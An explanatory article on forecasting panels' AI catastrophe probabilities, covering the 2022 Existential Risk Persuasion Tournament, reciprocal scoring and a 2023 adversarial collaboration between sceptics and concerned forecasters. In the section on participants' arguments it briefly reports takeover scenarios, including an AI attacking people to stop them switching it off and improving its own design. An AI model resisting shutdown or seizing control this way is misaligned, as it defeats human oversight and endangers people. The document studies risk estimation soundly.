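# Superforecaster and expert panels as independent sources of AI catastrophe probabilities

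## Why regulators might ask outsiders for the probability of an AI catastrophe

A forecasting panel is a chosen group of people who answer the same probability questions under set rules. In recent years researchers have asked such panels how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to kill a large share of humanity. Some panellists are domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of AI, biosecurity or a related subject. Others are superforecasters, people who predicted world events more accurately than almost everyone else in earlier competitions. In a 2022 tournament the median superforecaster gave AI about a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, while the median domain expert gave it 12%.

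Governments might have a practical use for these forecasts. Regulators of other dangerous industries often specify how much risk they will accept. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collect these examples and ask whether regulators could set similar limits for the most advanced AI models. They think such limits should only inform decisions for now because risk estimates are so unreliable, but regulators would still need someone to supply those estimates.

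### Who could supply the number

The developer knows most about the model because it holds the test results and the records of how customers use the product, but it also stands to lose money if the estimated risk is too high. Koessler and colleagues expect companies subject to a limit on risk to be tempted to produce artificially low estimates, because the process leaves enough room for judgement that a company can get the result it wants "with an added veneer of plausibility". Even an honest analyst who faces a dozen defensible assumptions may settle on the ones that imply less risk if their employer wants to launch soon.

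The European Union lets AI developers estimate the risks of their own models. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, describes one way to comply. A company that signs the code estimates the probability and severity of each harm, writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and then decides whether to proceed. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of a number. CSET (2025), a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, thinks the requirement to set the criteria in advance offers some protection, because a company then can't relax them just before a launch. But a company whose model is close to a fixed limit has more reason to understate the risk. The Commission's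 AI Office receives the company's report, while the public sees at most a summary, which CSET considers a significant loss of scrutiny.

A regulator could have its own staff make the estimate. They have no AI products to sell, and they may hold information that no developer has, such as intelligence about who wants to misuse AI and where society is vulnerable. Koessler and colleagues think that checking companies' figures may eventually force regulators to produce their own. But finding the staff is difficult. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission chapter urged the Commission to enlarge its AI safety unit to 100 staff and complained that watching the frontier of AI development and thinking about its consequences was "nobody's job" at the AI Office. A regulator's staff also answer to a government, which may have its own hopes for the industry.

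An outside panel would normally see no unreleased models or confidential tests, so it starts with less information than the developer. But it can have less of a financial stake in the answer and can use the same procedure each time. Its value to a regulator depends on whether its estimates are independent and comparable.

At a minimum, independent panellists should work outside the developer, gain nothing from a particular answer, and reach their probabilities without starting from the developer's. Existing panels meet this standard only in part. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited the kind of experts policymakers would be inclined to consult, including key technical staff at the leading AI companies. An employee with shares in a laboratory has a stake in a low probability, while someone whose organisation campaigns about the dangers of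 AI may have a stake in a high one. Excluding everyone with a stake might leave few AI experts, so it is probably more workable to record affiliations and report the answers by group. Murphy and colleagues did this and found only small differences between people from industry, policy, economics and computer science, though their questions concerned AI progress and adoption, not mass death.

A regulator needs comparable risk estimates to tell whether one developer's model is riskier than another's, or whether the risk has grown since last year. Two companies' estimates will rarely be comparable if each company chooses its own criteria and format, as the European code allows. A panel could provide comparable estimates if it answered the same questions every time.

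### A degree of belief

One in a billion per flight-hour is a claim about frequency, and engineers can test it, at least in part, against failures they have counted. There are no AI catastrophes to count, so a probability for one expresses how strongly somebody believes it will happen. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 5% probability should be indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if they draw a red ball from an urn with five red balls among 100, assuming they could collect the prize either way. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), who asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, caution that their figures summarise what the experts believe and that nobody has calibrated them against real-world frequencies.

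Such beliefs still have to obey the rules of probability. Nobody can coherently give human extinction a higher probability than a wider event that includes it, or think a catastrophe more likely by 2050 than by 2100. But coherent beliefs can still be wrong, and a regulator might fairly wonder why an opinion should count for more when it is stated as a percentage.

One reason to ask for a probability is that verbal forecasts are hard to check. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context, so events hardly ever prove the speaker wrong. Anyone can check a forecaster's numerical forecasts once she has answered enough questions. If she is well calibrated, roughly one in ten of the events to which she gives 10% will happen.

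### How superforecasters earned the name

In 2011 IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, began a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project, a team around the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock at the University of Pennsylvania, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project selected the first superforecasters. The first year began with 2,246 participants. At the end of it, the researchers took the 60 best performers, whom they describe as the top 2%, and put them into five teams of twelve for the second year.

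One tournament question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) gives others, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011, or whether Brent crude oil futures would pass $115 a barrel. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Later studies use "superforecaster" slightly more broadly. Murphy and colleagues also count people with a very accurate record on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, though most superforecasters still come from the original tournament.

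The project measured accuracy with the Brier score. For every possible outcome, the scorer takes the difference between the forecast and reality (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not), squares it, and adds up the squares. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives the event a probability *p* therefore scores 2(1 − *p*)² if it happens and 2*p*² if it does not. Zero is perfect, and 2 is the worst possible score. Suppose that Anna gives an event 90% and Ben gives it 75%:

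| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| Ben, 75% | 0.125 | 1.125 |

Anna scores better if the event happens and worse if it does not. Some authors, including Tetlock and colleagues, count only the squared error on the event itself. This halves every score and gives a scale from 0 to 1, so comparing scores across studies requires checking which version each one used.

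Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. If Anna believes 75% but says 90% to look decisive, her expected score is 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 1.62 = 0.42. If she says 75%, she can expect a lower (better) score of 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125 = 0.375. Statisticians call the rule "strictly proper" because misstating any belief, in either direction, worsens the expected score.

A single question is weak evidence of who forecasts better, so the researchers averaged scores over many questions and days. In the second year, on questions open for at least a month, superforecasters averaged 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last, while untrained people working alone averaged 0.46 and 0.26. Some experts the project consulted had expected the first year's best forecasters to fall back towards the average, as lucky people do, but *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters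 as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed accurate two years in a row. It is less clear how much of this came from the individuals, since they had also gained able teammates and a flattering title. Tetlock and colleagues planned further experiments to measure the title's effect.

### Why nobody can grade a forecast for 2100

The scoring formula requires an outcome, recorded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a catastrophe "by 2100", a 0 can't be recorded until the century ends. A 1 could be recorded sooner, though after an extinction hardly anyone would be left to record it. A single outcome would also reveal little about which forecaster was better. If one forecaster says 1%, another says 0.1%, and nothing happens, they score 0.0002 and 0.000002. Their errors on ordinary questions would be much larger than that gap, although a regulator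 would care very much about a tenfold difference in risk.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose two ways to score forecasters without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. Organisers can ask about earlier events that may be signs of the later one, and score those forecasts in the normal way. They can also use reciprocal scoring, in which two teams of accurate forecasters try to predict each other's median answer, and get scores within days. Karger and colleagues call this a silver standard and want organisers to treat it with caution, as an imperfect substitute for real outcomes. One team may predict the other's median exactly while both are wrong about AI.

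Superforecasters who are asked about 2100 have a proven record only on other questions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, by the organisers of the 2022 tournament, describes it as a record "over short time horizons". The record may well reflect a general skill in weighing uncertain evidence, but it cannot show whether that skill extends across eight decades and to a kind of event that has never happened.

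### Event, deadline and conditions

In the 2022 tournament, an AI catastrophe meant that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. AI extinction meant that AI drives humanity extinct or reduces the population below 5,000. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that perhaps nothing in recorded history has killed more than 10% of humanity that quickly, since Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's population, but over several decades.

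Changing the definition of a catastrophe can easily affect its estimated probability more than differences of opinion do. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues questioned in late 2025 gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. That is higher than the 2% and 12% estimated in 2022, but the questions differed too much for the figures alone to show which group was more worried. In the 2025 survey, a harm was catastrophic if it exceeded, for example, one million deaths or $100 billion in losses, whereas the 2022 threshold was 10% of humanity, or some 800 million people. The lower threshold makes a catastrophe more likely, but the shorter deadline makes it less likely, since it allows five years instead of the 78 between 2022 and 2100. The 21.5% also assumes business as usual, in which companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks.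 In that scenario the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, but only five stayed above 10% when the same experts assumed practical countermeasures.

Forecasts can also cover different kinds of event. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project that asked about "existential catastrophe", defined to include very low self-reported well-being as well as extinction and large falls in population. Under that definition, AI could cause a catastrophe without killing anyone.

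The meaning of a risk limit depends on which hazards it covers, as American rocket-launch rules show. They once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast), and later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three together. Koessler and colleagues observe that the total allowed risk hardly changed, even though the new figure is more than three times the old one. They recommend that AI regulators also specify where the harm may occur and which chains of causation count. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, they would usually prefer an estimate of the increase due to AI to an estimate of the total risk. The panels' 2022 question about AI covered every developer's models for the rest of the century, so a regulator assessing a single model cannot derive from either the 2% or the 12% how much risk that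 model adds.

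## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The estimates of 2% and 12% come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger were among the project's leaders. The tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and climate change, and offered prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Each group might be expected to learn from the other, since the experts knew more about the dangers and the superforecasters had more practice at turning evidence into probabilities. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the plan as getting both groups to converge on good predictions, but four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

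### Who took part and what they did

The tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, according to the organisers' report. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, and the other 15 studied long-run threats to humanity in general. FRI's overview page, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and a post about the AI forecasts that FRI wrote with Rose Hadshar reverse the two totals. That must be a mistake, because the post's own table shows that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

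Participants went through four stages. They first forecast alone, then discussed their answers in teams. Superforecasters and experts exchanged views only later, after some had already been working for months. Each team wrote a "rationale" summarizing its members' main arguments for higher and lower probabilities, and everyone could revise their forecasts until 31 October.

The tournament had 59 questions, ranging from events in the next few years to human extinction by 2100. The organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. They gave prizes for accurate forecasts of near-term events and for rationales that helped other participants forecast better. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring.

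### How reciprocal scoring works

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the basic method, in which two teams predict each other's median and each forecaster earns more the closer her prediction is. She can't see what the other team is doing, but she knows its members are good forecasters trying to work out the answer, so her best way to predict their conclusion may be to work out the answer herself.

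A forecaster might also look for a shortcut. Suppose three forecasters must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all write zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick internet search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these would win the prize, and nobody could gain by being the only one to change her answer. Karger and colleagues show that only the 500 million answer is stable if the forecasters know that at least one of them will always do the serious modelling, and if they expect anyone who does it to arrive at the same number.

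A little algebra shows what can go wrong when forecasters expect each other to disagree. Suppose a forecaster's best estimate of the truth is *t*, and she expects the other forecasters to average *m*. She cares about being right with weight *a* and about winning the prize with weight *b*. If she loses *a*(*f* − *t*)² + *b*(*f* − *m*)² by submitting the forecast *f*, she does best with

*f* = (*at* + *bm*) / (*a* + *b*).

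In Karger and colleagues' model, everyone's evidence is correct on average, so a forecaster has no reason to expect the others' forecasts to be higher or lower than hers, and she reports what she believes. But suppose she thinks the true risk is 10%, expects the others to say 2%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. Her best forecast is then (10 + 3 × 2) / 4 = 4%. Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters have little reason to expect bias from people with excellent records. That is plausible for next year's oil price, but less so for AI, where each side in 2022 had reason to think the other was mistaken.

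Private knowledge creates a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an important but obscure article has an incentive to ignore it if she thinks the other team has missed it. Large teams that share information reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Karger and colleagues also worry that friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers in advance, and suggest keeping team membership anonymous or using more than two teams.

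They tested the incentive in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. Participants predicted the end-of-month values of ten quantities, such as oil prices and new COVID-19 cases. Some heard that $100 bonuses would go to the five people whose predictions were closest to the real outcomes, and others that the bonuses would go to the five closest to the predictions of a superforecaster panel. The rest heard that the organisers would draw the winners at random.

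People trying to match the panel were about as accurate as people trying to match reality. Their median scores on a standardised scale of error, where lower is better, were −0.52 and −0.53, compared with −0.34 for those in the random draw. Predicting the panel worked slightly less well when researchers scored people's whole range of probabilities instead of their central guess (−0.51 against −0.61). The method therefore seems to make people try harder than they would without an incentive. But the panel was forecasting events less than four weeks away, which superforecasters do very well (their own median was −0.87), so predicting the panel's forecasts was close to predicting the outcomes. The experiment can't show whether the same would hold for forecasts about 2100.

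FRI changed the method for the tournament. Participants gave their own probability for each long-run event, and separately predicted the typical answer of the superforecasters and of the experts. Only the predictions about other people counted towards the reciprocal score. Suppose that the superforecasters' median for some event turns out to be 2% and the experts' 12%, and that the organisers add up the squared errors in percentage points:

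| Forecaster | Own belief | Prediction for superforecasters | Prediction for experts | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 25% | 3% | 10% | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| David | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1 + 64 = 65 |

Clara easily beats David, although her own belief is far above both medians. This version gives her no reason to disguise what she thinks, since she can say 25% and still win. It also doesn't reward her for improving the 25%, except to the extent that studying the subject helps her predict other people. The tournament's published medians for 2050 and 2100 come from unrewarded answers like her 25%.

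### What the two groups predicted

Hadshar gives the following medians. "Experts" here means only the AI experts, and the thresholds for catastrophe and extinction are the same for nuclear weapons as for AI.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | 30 experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
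| AI extinction | 29 experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

The two groups' forecasts differ proportionally more for 2030 than for 2100. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but less than six times for 2100. For extinction, the ratio falls from 200 to about eight. The ratio of 200 deserves little weight, because few people can reliably tell a chance of one in a million from one in 100,000. The medians also don't show the wide disagreement within each group.

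The two groups seem to disagree mostly about whether a catastrophe will happen at all. Dividing each group's median extinction probability for 2100 by its median catastrophe probability suggests that superforecasters think about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and experts 25%. This difference is small compared with the nearly sixfold gap between their catastrophe probabilities. The percentages are only a rough guide, because dividing two medians doesn't give the median person's view.

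The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Hadshar overstates the extinction ratio as "roughly an order of magnitude". Alexander suggests that the ranking may reverse because some people would probably survive a nuclear war in bunkers or on remote islands, while a hostile AI could deliberately hunt for survivors.

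The nuclear forecasts also suggest that the gap between the groups has causes that aren't specific to AI. Experts on nuclear weapons put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' figure, and the ratio for AI was similar. The forecasts are consistent with two explanations. Specialists may know of dangers that outsiders miss, or people who already fear a particular disaster may be more likely to make a career of studying it.

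Although the two groups disagreed about the size of the risk from AI, both wanted to put more resources into reducing it. Before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce the various risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. FRI also asked how they would allocate $50 billion if nobody were already spending anything on these risks. AI again came first, except among superforecasters after the tournament, who put nuclear weapons ahead of it. Hadshar suggests that participants thought AI was underfunded relative to other risks. Someone who considers a risk unlikely can still give it high priority if few people are working on it.

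### The arguments on each side

The two groups gave similar answers when they had past data to work from. Alexander notes that they broadly agreed about the extent of global warming and how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed about events without precedent. The team rationales in Hadshar's post show what they argued about in the case of AI.

Participants disagreed about how far AI would advance. Sceptics pointed to decades of failed predictions and doubted that building larger systems would alone keep producing better ones. Others found recent progress impressive and noted that it had outpaced earlier forecasts. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, found that many of his colleagues suspected another round of hype. They remembered that other technologies, such as the internet, had done less for economic growth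 than enthusiasts predicted. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. But McCluskey suspected that the man had other doubts of the same kind that they never discussed.

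Timing can explain only part of the gap, since the median superforecaster put extinction by 2100 at 1% even if AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrived by 2070. The teams also argued about how an AI could kill nearly everyone. Sceptics thought the logistics would be extremely difficult because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would have little reason to use resources to reach them, and humans would defend themselves. The other side listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies not yet invented. They also argued that an AI might improve its own design until further methods became available, and that it might need to succeed only once.

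Participants also debated why an AI would do such a thing. Sceptics argued that AI systems would have no ill will, and might look for resources in space instead of on Earth. Their opponents replied that ill will was unnecessary. An AI pursuing some other goal might attack people to stop them switching it off, or use up resources they need to live. It might alter the environment for its own purposes, for instance by cooling the planet, or fight another AI while humans died in the crossfire.

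The participants also disagreed about whether people would keep control of AI. Some expected governments to regulate AI effectively and companies to keep it away from critical systems because the danger was obvious. Others thought companies would hand those systems over to AI because it would run them much more efficiently. These participants also feared that safety research was falling behind, and that if AI improved suddenly, people might have only a few chances to get its goals right.

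It isn't obvious what evidence from 2022 could have settled these arguments, because the two sides disagreed about who had the burden of proof. A sceptic could reasonably ask for one complete and workable route to extinction. Someone more worried could reasonably reply that we should not expect to foresee the method of an opponent cleverer than ourselves.

### Why so few people changed their minds

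People who start with different views but weigh the same evidence rationally should usually move closer together. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the version of the study published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence this way. They suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views. Forecasters have less reason to question their favourite arguments when predicting events in 2100 than when predicting next month's, because a mistake won't soon embarrass them.

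Karger and colleagues support this explanation with two findings about the participants most convinced that AI is dangerous. These participants made particularly extreme forecasts over the long range but not the short range. They also overestimated how much long-range risk other participants saw in AI, as people might if they had mostly collected arguments for their own side.

Neither finding is decisive. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable than today's systems should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. The overestimates are harder to explain this way, but people often assume that others agree with them, and someone who makes that mistake can still be right about AI. The explanation should apply to the sceptics too, since a superforecaster who has seen many alarming predictions fail could easily spend four months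 finding more examples.

Participants have suggested less psychological reasons for the lack of agreement. By the time superforecasters and experts met, some were tired, and the organisers had dropped the first team stage's requirement to post in the discussions. One participant thought that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another said he had often changed his mind in conversation but doubted he had ever done so in a written comment thread, and had wanted to arrange calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. If they are right, the tournament is better evidence of how hard it is to persuade busy people in writing than of whether the two sides could ever agree.

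### The forecasters who best predicted other people

FRI also found that people with high reciprocal scores generally saw less danger than the rest. Among the 16 superforecasters in the top fifth, the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 1.82%, a little below the 2.13% for all superforecasters. The difference was much larger among AI experts. The five in the top fifth gave a median of 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts, and their median for extinction was 0.24%, compared with 3% for the full group.

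If people who are good at predicting others are also good at predicting the world, this is a reason to trust the lower estimates. Hadshar cites some evidence that the two skills go together on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they do over eight decades. Five experts is also a very small group, so their median could move a long way if one or two of them changed their minds.

Hadshar also raises the more specific objection that superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may know how the others think, which would raise their scores without making them better judges of AI.

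A further problem is that people tend to assume others share their views. In the table above, Clara did well because she knew that her view was unusual. If most people who believe the risk is 25% expect others to give similar forecasts, they will score badly, and people whose own beliefs happen to lie near the medians will score well, whether the true risk is 25% or close to zero. Karger and colleagues found that the most worried participants did overestimate other people's forecasts, so this probably explains some of the link between high scores and low estimates.

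The tournament also fits poorly with the original case for reciprocal scoring, which assumed that forecasters would expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer. In 2022 both groups had months to work on the question, yet one group's estimate was still several times the other's. Asking for a separate prediction of each group's answer, as FRI did, handles this disagreement better than asking for a single prediction, but it also makes the score more clearly a test of how well people know each group. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, FRI says it hopes that questions due in 2030 will show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead take a different view of the longer-term risks.

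### Were these the right experts?

The most common criticism concerns recruitment. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to find the most useful ways to do good, and many of them regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. Tetlock's team had looked for participants partly within the movement. Its advertisement on the movement's online forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked interested people to answer some questions about their views on existential risk.

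The organisers recruited more widely than this suggests, contacting university departments and company laboratories as well as groups that work on existential risk. Two analysts independently checked applicants' publications and careers, and a third settled disagreements. The chosen experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. However, McCluskey, who met only a small fraction of the participants, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, the method behind modern AI. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with.

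The organisers themselves warned that their experts might not represent their fields. The 42% figure covers all 80 experts, so it doesn't show how many of the 30 behind the AI median had ties to the movement. It also doesn't show whether the movement made people worried about AI, because some may have joined after studying AI and becoming worried. About 44% of experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. That difference probably reflects both knowledge and commitment to a cause. The criticism does show, however, that the 12% median shouldn't be read as the opinion of AI researchers in general.

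The estimate also depends on which forecasters are asked. In the summer of 2022, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 6%, nearly three times the superforecasters' final median. Alexander suspects that the site attracts people who already worry about such risks. A regulator relying on forecasts would therefore have to decide which group to consult.

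Many of the recruits left before the end. *Deep Analysis*, an unverified comparison of the study's two published versions that the AI model Claude produced for The Unjournal, quotes the journal article as counting 111 people who completed all four stages, 72 of them superforecasters and 39 experts, which means 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. People who agree to spend months debating human extinction are already unusual, and experts who stay to the end may be more so. One reader of the results suggested that such people are unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone.

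The dropouts probably affected the medians less than these figures suggest. The results include 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts, so FRI must have kept the forecasts of many people who left early. But someone who left in August could not be persuaded by arguments made in October, so keeping these early forecasts may make the groups look more stubborn than they were.

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* in July 2024 and *Evaluation 2* three days later. According to *Deep Analysis*, the reviewers criticised the lack of training for participants and asked whether showing people earlier forecasts had pulled their answers towards those numbers. They also thought that the ranges FRI published around its medians did not properly capture the uncertainty. Such a range estimates how far the median might have moved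 if FRI had recruited a different sample of similar people. It can be narrow even when every forecaster is very unsure, and it does not account for the possibility that the whole group is wrong.

*Deep Analysis* also quotes the journal article on anonymity. Participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage, and Karger and colleagues now think this "may have been a mistake", since people change their minds more easily in private. Many other expert panels keep participants anonymous for this reason. FRI could test the idea by running the same discussion with and without names.

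### Incentives and effort

Alexander thinks that incentives explain little of the result. A forecaster who cares only about winning might say that human extinction will never happen, since nobody could collect a prize after it, and an expert might exaggerate the danger to make her field look important. But most of the money rewarded other things, such as good arguments and forecasts of smaller events, and the participants knew that survival until 2100 would reveal little about whose forecast was better. They therefore had little to gain by misreporting their beliefs or by working hard on them, so the better question is how much thought they put into their numbers.

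McCluskey's account suggests that participants often gave the AI questions little attention. The tournament covered so many questions that few people could study any of them closely, and superforecasters new to AI also had to consider pandemics, nuclear war and the climate. Alexander doubts that even a clever person can absorb an unfamiliar argument in a couple of months of discussion under those conditions. However, when FRI went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed the public conversation about AI, they mostly kept their original views.

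McCluskey would have preferred to skip most of the 59 questions and concentrate on a few cruxes, such as when advanced AI would become dangerous if its goals were wrong, and how suddenly it would pass from human to superhuman ability. In FRI's next project on the subject, in 2023, a small group debated only the risks from AI.

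## Structured debate between forecasters who disagree about AI risk

According to Morris, a researcher at FRI, superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament often agreed on questions about the next few years while disagreeing about extinction, so the near-term results would favour neither side. In April and May 2023 FRI therefore ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

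### Eight weeks of debate

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that FRI recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and FRI expected each of them to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested many of them. FRI chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups does not show how much experts and superforecasters differ in general.

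The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A fall to 4,000 people followed by a recovery would have counted as extinction under the 2022 definition, but would not count as an existential catastrophe here. Very low well-being would not count either, although the project's short summary might suggest otherwise. FRI asked about well-being in a separate survey.

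The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. These small changes had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the attention AI had begun to get from governments and the public after GPT-4's release. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered theirs.

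The groups also disagreed about less severe disasters. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%. Their disagreement was therefore not mainly about whether a few people could survive. The sceptics still took a 1% risk seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity exactly as they would to a 25% chance.

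Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about much more than AI.

### Did the two sides understand each other?

Some readers of the 2022 results suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the case for worrying about AI. In the later debate, the sceptics read background essays on that case and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views.

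At the end, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants described the sceptics' case much as the sceptics did themselves, and the sceptics described the concerned case almost as well. But a reader who commented on FRI's summary noticed that the sceptics left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, which was that survival requires many things to go right.

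The omission matters because the sceptics' leading argument, that extinction would require many things to go wrong, has the same form. If extinction takes five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 3%, but if survival takes five such steps, the risk is about 97%. Someone who understood every individual argument could still reach either number, depending on which outcome she treats as requiring the five steps.

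Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate", which seems right, because they judged for themselves how similar the summaries were. Morris had proposed a stricter method, the "ideological Turing test", in which people argue for their opponents' position and try to pass as sincere believers. The concerned group also put in far fewer hours than the sceptics, and three of its members were dissatisfied with the sceptics, while only one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

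### Measuring a crux

To test whether the groups expected different things by 2030, FRI looked for cruxes, earlier events that would change people's forecasts for 2100. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. FRI then worked out the risk if it did not happen. With *C* for the crux and *U* for the ultimate outcome, the law of total probability requires that

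P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* if *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U* if not *C*).

Suppose that Emma is worried about AI and Frank is not, and that they consider some alarming event that may happen by 2030:

| | Emma | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.2% |
| Chance of the event by 2030 | 25% | 5% |
| Risk if the event happens | 38% | 2.1% |
| Risk if it does not | 14% | 0.1% |

Emma's numbers are consistent because 0.25 × 38 + 0.75 × 14 = 20, and Frank's because 0.05 × 2.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.2.

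FRI defines the *value of information* of a question as how much a person should expect the answer to change her belief. An event that would terrify Emma has little value of information if she is almost sure it won't happen. A change from probability *p* to probability *q* counts as

*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)),

and the value of information is the average of this quantity over the two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. The logarithms give changes in small probabilities more weight than simple subtraction would. FRI then compares the result with the most that anyone could learn, which is what an infallible oracle would reveal by saying whether the catastrophe will happen. The event in the example is worth about 6% of an oracle to Emma and 13% to Frank.

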